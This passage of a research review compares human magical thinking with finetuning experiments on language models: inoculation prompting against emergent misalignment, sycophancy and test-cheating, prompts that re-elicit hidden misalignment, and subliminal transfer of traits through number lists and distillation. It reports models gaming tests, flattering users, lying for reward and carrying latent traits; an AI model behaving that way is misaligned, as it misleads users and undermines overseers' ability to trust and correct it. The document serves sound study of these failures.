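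Even if co-occurrence turned out to predict how far a trait spreads, two explanations would remain. The model might have inferred what sort of speaker recommends gazpacho, or cold dishes and summer might share weights because they appeared together in pretraining. Researchers could tell these apart by keeping the same recommendations but giving another reason for them, for example with a system prompt saying that the kitchen's stove is broken.

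## Whether context or knowing better removes the effect

If a cook recommends gazpacho because the stove is broken, the recommendation isn't evidence that the cook likes cold food. A model that makes sensible inferences should stop drawing that conclusion once it knows about the stove. Magical thinking can persist even when people know better. The students with the sugar bottles knew why the cyanide label was there, and many still hesitated. Adding "not" to a label, or asking people to answer in amounts of money, weakened such reactions but didn't remove them.

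A similar test for models is to give an innocent reason for bad behaviour during finetuning and check whether the behaviour still spreads. Inoculation prompting does roughly this. Researchers request the behaviour in the training prompts, which supplies the reason, and leave the request out when they test the model.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

Two groups developed inoculation prompting independently and then agreed on the name. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned a small Qwen model on answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary finetuning taught the model both habits. When every training prompt also said "You always respond in Spanish," the model later answered in capitalized English 75% of the time, although it had seen no examples of that. When the training prompts asked for capitals instead, it later answered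 in ordinary Spanish 96% of the time. The 75% fell to 35% under a slightly different test prompt, so the method was sensitive to wording even in this simple case.

Tan and colleagues then tried it on emergent misalignment. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on cheating at tasks or on unpopular tastes, and put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the system prompt of every example. When tested without that prompt, the models were much less misaligned than models trained on the same examples without it. They still wrote insecure code and expressed unpopular tastes, so they had learned those narrow behaviors.

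In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) wanted models to learn something useful from flawed examples. One dataset contained Python solutions that passed the single test shown in the prompt without solving the problem. The inoculated prompts asked for code that would pass only that test. Models trained with these requests later cheated less and solved more problems than models trained on the same solutions without them. With two of the four wordings, they solved more than they had before finetuning, even though every training example was a cheat. The method also reduced hostile replies, agreement with users' wrong answers, and a false association between restaurants' ambiance and their ratings.

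In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a small Qwen model. After training, GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trained trait. In the inoculated versions, each training example contained one of three requests, chosen at random.

| Training data | Score without requests | Score with requests |
|---|---|---|
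| Moderately evil answers | 34.3 | 2.0 |
| Extremely evil answers | 91.7 | 31.6 |
| Sycophantic answers | 94.1 | 41.1 |

Using one fixed request worked better, cutting the sycophancy score to an average of 5.6 across nine different requests. But inoculation had almost no effect on a model that was already extremely evil when training began.

Small changes in wording could also make inoculation less effective. Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected against sycophancy much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct." In Tan and colleagues' experiments, calling the assistant "malicious" nearly eliminated misalignment, while calling it "evil" was much less effective. Preliminary results from Wichers and colleagues suggest that the protection can weaken with longer training. In two of their six models, inoculation also made the model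 more likely to misbehave when asked to.

### Why a request might work

On the inference view of Marks and colleagues, a flaw is not evidence of malice if the user requested it. In the earlier example with three types of programmer, a single unexplained flaw raised the probability of malice from 1% to 22%. Suppose instead that the user requests a flaw and each type complies 95% of the time. Because all three types are equally likely to produce the flaw, seeing it leaves the probabilities at 90% careful, 9% careless and 1% malicious, however many times it appears.

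This works only if the types comply equally often. Suppose the malicious programmer always complies and the careful one does so 99% of the time. The careful programmer starts out 90 times as likely, but after 448 examples the malicious one is more likely. Decent assistants probably refuse more than 1% of the time. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to elicit bad advice or broader misalignment from models before finetuning, possibly because the models refused. A strict Bayesian reasoner could still conclude that the Assistant was malicious after thousands of inoculated examples. The success of inoculation therefore fits a looser version of the inference view better than a strict one.

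The by-product view also predicts inoculation. In the toy model of a single training step, a request for code had a 12% chance of getting a harmful answer, and training on such an answer raised the bored user's chance of getting one from 12% to 25%. Suppose the training prompt had also asked for harm, and this had already raised its chance of a harmful answer to 90%. The gap between that chance and 100% would have been 10 percentage points instead of 88, so the same step would have raised the bored user's chance only to 13%.

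Tan and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which the request makes the behaviour less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change. Wichers and colleagues found supporting evidence in four of their five tests, where prompts that brought out the behaviour more strongly before finetuning tended to work better as inoculations, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The fifth test used a model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Some requests still worked as inoculations there, even though none had made the model cheat before finetuning. Perhaps the model learned to follow the request early in training, which would have left less to learn from the remaining examples.

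These two explanations are hard to separate. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes inoculation as "explaining away" the behaviour, but defines this using only the model's probabilities:

amount explained = log(probability of the reply with the request) − log(probability without it)

If a request raises the probability of a reply from 1% to 50%, the amount explained is log 50, or about 3.9. A model could produce those probabilities by inferring what sort of character would comply, or simply because such requests usually come before such replies.

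### Is the behaviour only tied to the prompt?

Inoculated models may instead learn the bad behaviour but connect it with the training prompt, so it seems to disappear when researchers remove the prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. If this explanation is right, any fixed prompt should offer some protection, even one with no explanation of the behaviour.

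The researchers also tested irrelevant prompts such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." In most of their seven setups, at least some irrelevant prompts suppressed a trained trait, occasionally as effectively as real inoculation prompts. In the test with Spanish and capital letters, though, irrelevant prompts made the habits spread more. Inoculation prompts with fixed wording often suppressed traits that the researchers wanted to keep. Using thousands of rewordings usually restored at least some of those traits, but often restored the unwanted ones too. With insecure code, rewording eliminated the protection against emergent misalignment.

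These results are a problem for the inference view, because an explanation should still work when someone rephrases it. Grant and colleagues found that one fixed request worked better than three, which supports the same conclusion. But Riché and Warncke used small models and did only one training run for each result. They also don't think conditionalization explains everything, and they believe that when inoculation works well, it mainly affects the unwanted trait.

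In other experiments, irrelevant prompts did little. Tan and colleagues compared two prompts about a model that writes code for users. Only the one that added that the code often contained a subtle error prevented emergent misalignment. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, random sentences left 97% of the evil score intact and neutral instructions left 95%. Prompts asking for sycophancy left 66% on average, and one cut the score to 12.1. That last result is hard to explain on the inference view, because a request for flattery doesn't explain cruelty, although a model that lumped bad traits together might behave this way.

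An experiment with names provides the best evidence against simple conditionalization. Tan and colleagues first taught a model to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob." They then finetuned it on more German answers. When the prompt during this second stage was "You are a helpful assistant," the model began speaking German as Bob too, but when the prompt was "You are Alice," it kept speaking Spanish as Bob.

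German spread less easily from "You are Alice" to "You are Bob" than it did from the other prompt, because the model already expected Alice to speak German. Wording alone can't explain the difference, since both prompts were fixed and "You are Alice" is more like "You are Bob" than the other prompt is. The result fits both the inference view and the idea that the model had little left to learn. In a similar experiment with capital letters, however, Alice's name gave less protection than a direct request, so an association taught this way doesn't always protect much.

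### When the prompt comes back

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen models on five kinds of bad advice, using a prompt that called the assistant malicious and evil (*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*). After training, the smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. A model that acts maliciously when told it is malicious may just be following instructions, so tests with harmless prompts are more informative.

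*Conditional misalignment* reports that prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant" also brought out misalignment in GPT-4.1 after inoculated training on insecure code, but not in the original model or in one trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues got misaligned answers even with the prompt "You write secure code."

This looks a lot like the bottle labeled "not poison", since a reassuring phrase has some of the effect of the thing it denies. A smaller experiment by Tan and colleagues is an even closer match. Their training data made GPT-4.1 more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. A training prompt saying that the model hated owls prevented this, but one saying that it loved birds did not. Hating owls is a poor explanation for choosing them, so the word "owl" seems to have mattered more than what the prompt said about them.

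The prompt's meaning sometimes mattered. In another experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, a prompt asking for right answers did not trigger misalignment. The original training prompt still triggered it in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers.

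Models trained to write insecure code for teaching are harder for the inference view to explain. They had seemed well behaved, as that view predicts. But *Conditional misalignment* reports that GPT-4.1 trained on these examples gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test prompt also mentioned preparing material for a class, even though the prompt said the answer would contain no intentional errors. The misalignment appeared mainly when the prompt mentioned teaching. A supporter of the inference view could say that complying with such requests is still slight evidence of malice, because decent assistants sometimes refuse them, but that doesn't explain why mentioning teaching made a difference. The effect isn't universal, since GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time on the same test.

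To predict which prompts would bring the behaviour back, Kwon and colleagues compared the model's activations just before it answered with its average activations on the inoculated training examples. In the smaller model, the similarity between the two had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misalignment, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the prompts' texts. For a model trained to write in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. Some of the test prompts for that model told it not to use capitals, which may be why similar wording predicted the behaviour so poorly.

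The researchers chose the layer with the highest correlation, which probably makes the method look better than it is, and they did not test whether changing the activations changed the behaviour. Measuring internal similarity also doesn't show why the model represents two prompts similarly. The prompts might call up the same character or share weights for some other reason.

Training can teach a model to distinguish these prompts. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds well-behaved examples under prompts that negate the request or are unrelated to it, which narrows the range of prompts that trigger the behaviour. The students understood the "not poison" label without first being given examples of safe bottles labeled that way, but they still hesitated.

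### Whether reasoning helps

A person who hesitates over a bottle because of its label can stop and remember where the label came from. *Conditional misalignment* describes a related experiment in which researchers finetuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on a Qwen model's wrong trivia answers, under a prompt that presented the wrong answers as a game. Some versions of the training data included Qwen's reasoning, which could give an innocent motive, such as that the user wanted an incorrect answer.

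When the game prompt was restored, DeepSeek gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time if it had trained on answers Qwen wrote without reasoning. The rate was 3.1% if the training data included Qwen's reasoning, and 6.3% if Qwen had reasoned but the researchers deleted the reasoning before training. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on DeepSeek reading an explanation.

The researchers also switched off DeepSeek's reasoning during the test, so they did not find out whether thinking before answering would help the model disregard a label. Their result concerns only what a model learns from examples that contain reasons.

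### A cyanide test for models

None of these experiments directly matches the cyanide test. The students had no training with the label, and they knew that it was arbitrary. Inoculation changes what a model learns, and it doesn't involve telling the model that a label is meaningless. Lehr and colleagues used false names in prompts but didn't tell the models that the names were false.

A closer version would use a model that can correctly identify its own family. The prompt would say that a coin toss picked the name Kingo, that the name gives no information about the model, and that nobody wants it to play a character called Kingo. Without that last statement, the model could reasonably take the name as an instruction to play one.

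Researchers would first ask the model what it could learn about itself from its name. If it correctly answered "nothing," they would have it rate two otherwise identical hospital chatbots, one built on Kingo and one on another invented model. They would swap the names between runs and compare the ratings with those from a prompt that mentioned Kingo without giving the model that name. If the model still preferred Kingo's chatbot after these controls, its preference would resemble the students' hesitation, because it would have acted on a label it had just said was uninformative. Running the test with reasoning on and off would show whether thinking about the coin toss removed the preference.

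## Whether traits pass through contact without resemblance

Under contagion, Frazer's other law, traits pass through contact, even without a label or a likeness. People don't want to wear a murderer's sweater even after it has been washed and looks like any other clean sweater.

The nearest thing to contact between two language models is training one on text that the other wrote. Developers often do this, which they call distillation, because it is a cheap way to copy a strong model's abilities. The model that writes the text is called the teacher, and the model that trains on it is called the student. If the teacher's text contains swearing and the student starts to swear, the student has only copied its training text. To count as contagion, a trait would have to pass through text that neither shows it nor resembles it.

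In the human experiments, a person judged an object that had touched something bad. A student model corresponds to the object rather than the person judging it, so the comparison is inexact. If a trait passes to the student, this shows that something like the law of contagion is true of models, but it doesn't show that models believe in it.

### Owls in the numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case of this kind in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the lists, without telling the copy anything about owls. *Subliminal Learning* (Willison, 2025) describes their illustration, in which the original GPT-4.1 gives "Dolphin" as its favourite animal and the trained copy gives "Owl."

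A teacher model told to love owls might mention owls in its answers, so Cloud and colleagues discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this filter removed 23% to 38% of the replies and that each student model trained on 10,000 of the rest.

OpenAI no longer offers the finetuning service that the original study relied on. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, therefore repeated the experiment on open models and added preferences for actors and politicians. They compared each student with a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference. In one comparison between two copies of Qwen, the control student named Donald Trump in about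 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher that preferred him named him in about 78%.

A simple classifier trained to tell a teacher's numbers from the control numbers scored 0.53, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing. The likeness view therefore seems unable to explain this transfer. The inference view doesn't explain it any better, since nobody knows what numbers a Trump supporter would pick.

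But the effect was inconsistent. Some Qwen students became *less* likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals. Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none. Training on chess moves also transferred preferences, though less strongly than training on numbers.

### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and training then changes the teacher slightly. If the student takes a small enough step toward imitating the teacher, on any text, that step can't make the student worse at what the teacher was trained to do.

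A single weight shows why. Suppose that raising this weight by 1 shifts the model's number predictions by *s*, and that learning to love owls changed the teacher's weight by *d*. The teacher's number predictions have then shifted by *s* × *d*. A training step changes the student's weight in proportion to the shift it has to imitate and to how strongly the weight affects the predictions:

student's change = learning rate × *s* × (*s* × *d*) = learning rate × *s*² × *d*

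Because *s*² can't be negative, the student's weight moves in the same direction as the teacher's, or not at all. With many weights, this is true of the overall change, but not always of each weight.

Suppose the student started from different weights, so that raising its version of this weight shifts its number predictions by *r* instead. The change in the student's weight is then proportional to *r* × *s* × *d*. If *s* is 2, *d* is 1 and *r* is −1, the product is −2, so imitating the teacher's numbers moves the weight in the wrong direction.

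The theorem doesn't apply to many of the teachers in the experiments, because their weights had not changed. They favored owls only because of a system prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student of such a teacher learns a fixed shift in its activations that imitates the effect of the prompt. Researchers have found the same kind of shift in other narrowly finetuned models. In either case, shared weights can explain the transfer without any belief or inference.

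An owl-loving teacher isn't needed either. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, started with lists of random numbers that no model had written. They estimated how training on each number would affect a model's preference for, say, elephants, then trained a new copy while skipping the numbers they estimated would weaken that preference. This changed which animal the model named as its favourite. The most useful numbers differed between models, even between those trained with the same recipe from different random starting points.

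In human magical thinking, contagion depends on an object's history, so two identical sweaters can feel different if a murderer wore one of them. Training a model is different, because identical lists of numbers will have the same effect no matter who wrote them. Still, a preference that passes from a teacher model to a student has a physical route, the training data, so someone who refuses to train a model on a malicious model's number lists is not thinking magically.

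### Transfer between model families

If a trait needs a shared starting point, it shouldn't pass between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found no transfer through numbers between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. After training on numbers from a tiger-loving OLMo, for example, Qwen named tigers 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4%.

With more training data, a trait can transfer weakly to a student from a different model family. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training.

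The most systematic test is Tang, Anand and Paulo's *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They mostly used Pythia, a family of small models with versions that differ only in their random starting weights or in the order of their pretraining data. They counted a run as a success if the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median increase in successful runs |
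|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Neither, and one was an OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the lowest of these success rates was far above chance, so a shared starting point makes transfer much stronger in Pythia but isn't necessary. In OLMo, sharing the starting weights alone helped no more than sharing the pretraining text alone. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's ability to write, so it may be weak evidence about ordinary distillation.

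Something other than a shared starting point must explain the remaining transfer. Tang and colleagues measured how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia, and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Perhaps several models learn similar faint associations between certain numbers and certain animals, which would make some of the transfer association rather than contagion. But Long and Paulo found that the useful numbers vary greatly between models, which counts against that idea.

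Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday questions while told to love something such as Catholicism, and filters remove every answer that seems to refer to it. Feng and colleagues listed words that hint at Catholicism, such as "grace" and "reverence," and still found one in about every 200 of the answers that remained. When they regenerated the data and filtered it with a different model, the students that could change in the fewest ways named Catholicism about half as often. So phantom transfer seems to depend partly on resemblance.

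Resemblance between traits may also affect which ones students pick up. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up both the teacher's trait and related ones, and that these traits form clusters.

### How much contact, and how long it lasts

In the human experiments, wearing a sweater for five minutes made it much less desirable. Models usually need more contact. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats. When training could freely change all of a student's weights, the student named cats only 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, such students developed a strong preference for cats. Repeating the same 10,000 sequences 40 times worked poorly compared with using new ones.

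Restricting the student made it more susceptible. When the researchers limited training to changing each block of weights in one direction, the student named cats 87% of the time after the same 25,800 sequences. They suggest that a student with plenty of freedom can memorize its examples, while a restricted one has to find a simple change that fits them all, such as loving cats. This effect of restriction has no obvious parallel in how people react to sweaters.

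The amount of contact needed also depends on the type of contact. Tang and colleagues had some students learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word, which contain much more information than the words it generated. A few hundred texts then produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. This is closer to the human pattern, in which a little contact produces most of the effect.

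*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that training on data from an ordinary Qwen teacher, with no added preference, changed which animals and plants student models from other families favoured. Without such a control, researchers could mistake the general effect of training on Qwen's output for the transfer of a particular trait.

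Vo and colleagues tested how long a trait lasts when it is passed down a chain of models. They finetuned Qwen to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy on numbers that model generated, trained another fresh copy on the second model's numbers, and continued for ten generations, repeating the whole process three times. When asked to choose an animal, the first teachers mentioned owls in every answer, their students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. Qwen without this finetuning never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

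Two of the three chains began with teachers chosen because they produced many usable number lists, so a typical chain might do worse. The comparison with people is also loose. People's aversion to a worn sweater barely faded over a year, but that finding concerns a single sweater, while Vo and colleagues' chain is more like folding a clean shirt against the sweater, then a second shirt against the first, and so on.

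The tenth generation also kept more of the trait than its answers showed. When the researchers removed Qwen's default system prompt, which they had used throughout training, these students stopped mentioning owls. On every question, however, their activations were still shifted toward those of an owl-loving teacher. Adding a student's shift to an untouched Qwen, at the highest strength tested, made it mention owls in 18.9% of answers even without the prompt. A trait that has disappeared from a model's behaviour may therefore still be present in the model, much as people suspect that something remains in the washed sweater.

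People also react more strongly to contact with bad sources than with good ones, and none of these experiments properly tests whether models do the same. Van der Weijden and colleagues found stronger transfer for politicians than for animals and suggest that socially loaded subjects may be easier to transmit. But they measured the relative increase, which can be very large for a name that the control student almost never gives. A fair test would compare a good trait with a bad one that is equally rare before training.

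### How the goblins got into the next model

ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin" is an example of contact in a commercial product. After the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company was not alarmed until GPT-5.4, when the increase was larger and it traced the cause to the "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy responses were only 2.5% of the total, but on average they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

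Shared weights could explain why the habit also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, but the habit also spread through the data. Training rewarded playful answers, some of which contained goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often in the answers it wrote during training. When OpenAI reused such answers as finetuning examples, it directly trained the model to mention goblins, which could put still more goblins in the next batch. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

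This loop involves contact but not contagion in the strict sense, because the text that carried the habit was full of goblins, like juice with the cockroach still in it. The small share of Nerdy conversations suggests that a limited source can matter, but the loop could also have increased the amount of goblin text in each round.

The habit was hard to remove. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. So OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool, and published a command for users who wanted them back. Goblins are not especially wicked, so the episode is not evidence about how strongly bad sources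 pass on their traits.

### Models that use a rival's name

A model can pick up a name as well as a habit. *Some models don't identify with their official name* describes a survey of 102 models, with questions such as "What is your name?" in English and Chinese. More than a third gave a rival's name at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so 77% of the time, and in one reply it began by reasoning about what it should say "As ChatGPT." Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT or DeepSeek, but only in Chinese.

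Each of these models may have trained on the rival's output. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* uses contradictions in what models say about their identity as one of its two measures of distillation. But a model that has to guess which AI assistant it is may simply choose a famous one. A reader of the survey pointed out that some models pretrained on text from before 2022, and finetuned without being given a name, claim to be Siri or Alexa.

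Training a model on another model's answers can change which model it says it is, even if the answers contain no names. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes finetuning models on 1,000 answers to everyday questions, after removing any that mentioned a model or an AI company. OLMo-3 called itself Claude 52.8% of the time after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 2.8% after training on answers written by people.

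This effect probably has a different explanation from the owl result. Rewriting Claude's answers in broken "caveman" English removed nearly all of the effect in two of the three models tested and more than half of it in the third, so most of the effect came from the writing style. Models with more recent pretraining text were also more susceptible, presumably because that text contains more examples of Claude's writing with Claude's name attached. A model trained to write like Claude therefore identifies itself as Claude, which is an example of the law of similarity, or of a sensible inference from style to author, rather than of contagion.

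A large Qwen model trained on Claude's answers called itself Claude 40.3% of the time, but it did not adopt Claude's opinions. When asked about Taiwan, it still called the island an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers, whereas Claude called the island's status "complex and contested."

### Claude's name or Claude's character?

Anthropic has accused Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of training on millions of answers from its model Claude. If Kimi has picked up Claude's character along with its name, telling Kimi that it is Claude should bring that character out. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* tested this on Kimi K3 and on GLM 5.2, another Chinese model that users had seen calling itself Claude. The researchers added one line to the system prompt, such as "You are Claude," and compared the models' behaviour with and without it.

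GLM's share of uncensored answers about politically sensitive subjects in China rose from 17% to 85%. But describing its developer as a Western company had a similar effect, so the name may have worked mainly as a clue about which country's rules applied. When a scenario offered GLM a reward for lying, its rate of lying fell from 63–69% to 22%. But other assistant identities, including ChatGPT, also lowered the rate, to 20–40%, and even a prompt containing only the date lowered it to 43%.

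GLM's writing style is better evidence of a Claude character, though the researchers chose by hand which phrases to count. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 88% of its answers with a phrase like "I want to be direct with you." GLM did this 12% of the time by default and 42% when told it was Claude. It also used "I appreciate" in 61% of its answers, compared with Claude's 1%. GLM seems to have learned a caricature of Claude, which could have come from text about Claude as well as from Claude's own answers.

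Kimi showed almost the opposite pattern. It called itself Claude in four of ten answers with no system prompt, but telling it that it was Claude barely changed how it wrote or behaved. It was already about as honest as Claude in the lying scenarios, but so was GPT-5.2. Kimi also used Claude's typical opening phrase only 11% of the time. The researchers suggest that any Claude material had merged into Kimi's default persona, but the results would look much the same if Kimi had picked up little more than the name.

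The researchers ran their test on July 17, 2026. When they repeated it three days later, Kimi no longer called itself Claude in any of 40 answers. They suspect that someone changed how the model was served. A hidden instruction could have stopped Kimi from using the name without altering any weights, so whatever made it call itself Claude may still be there.
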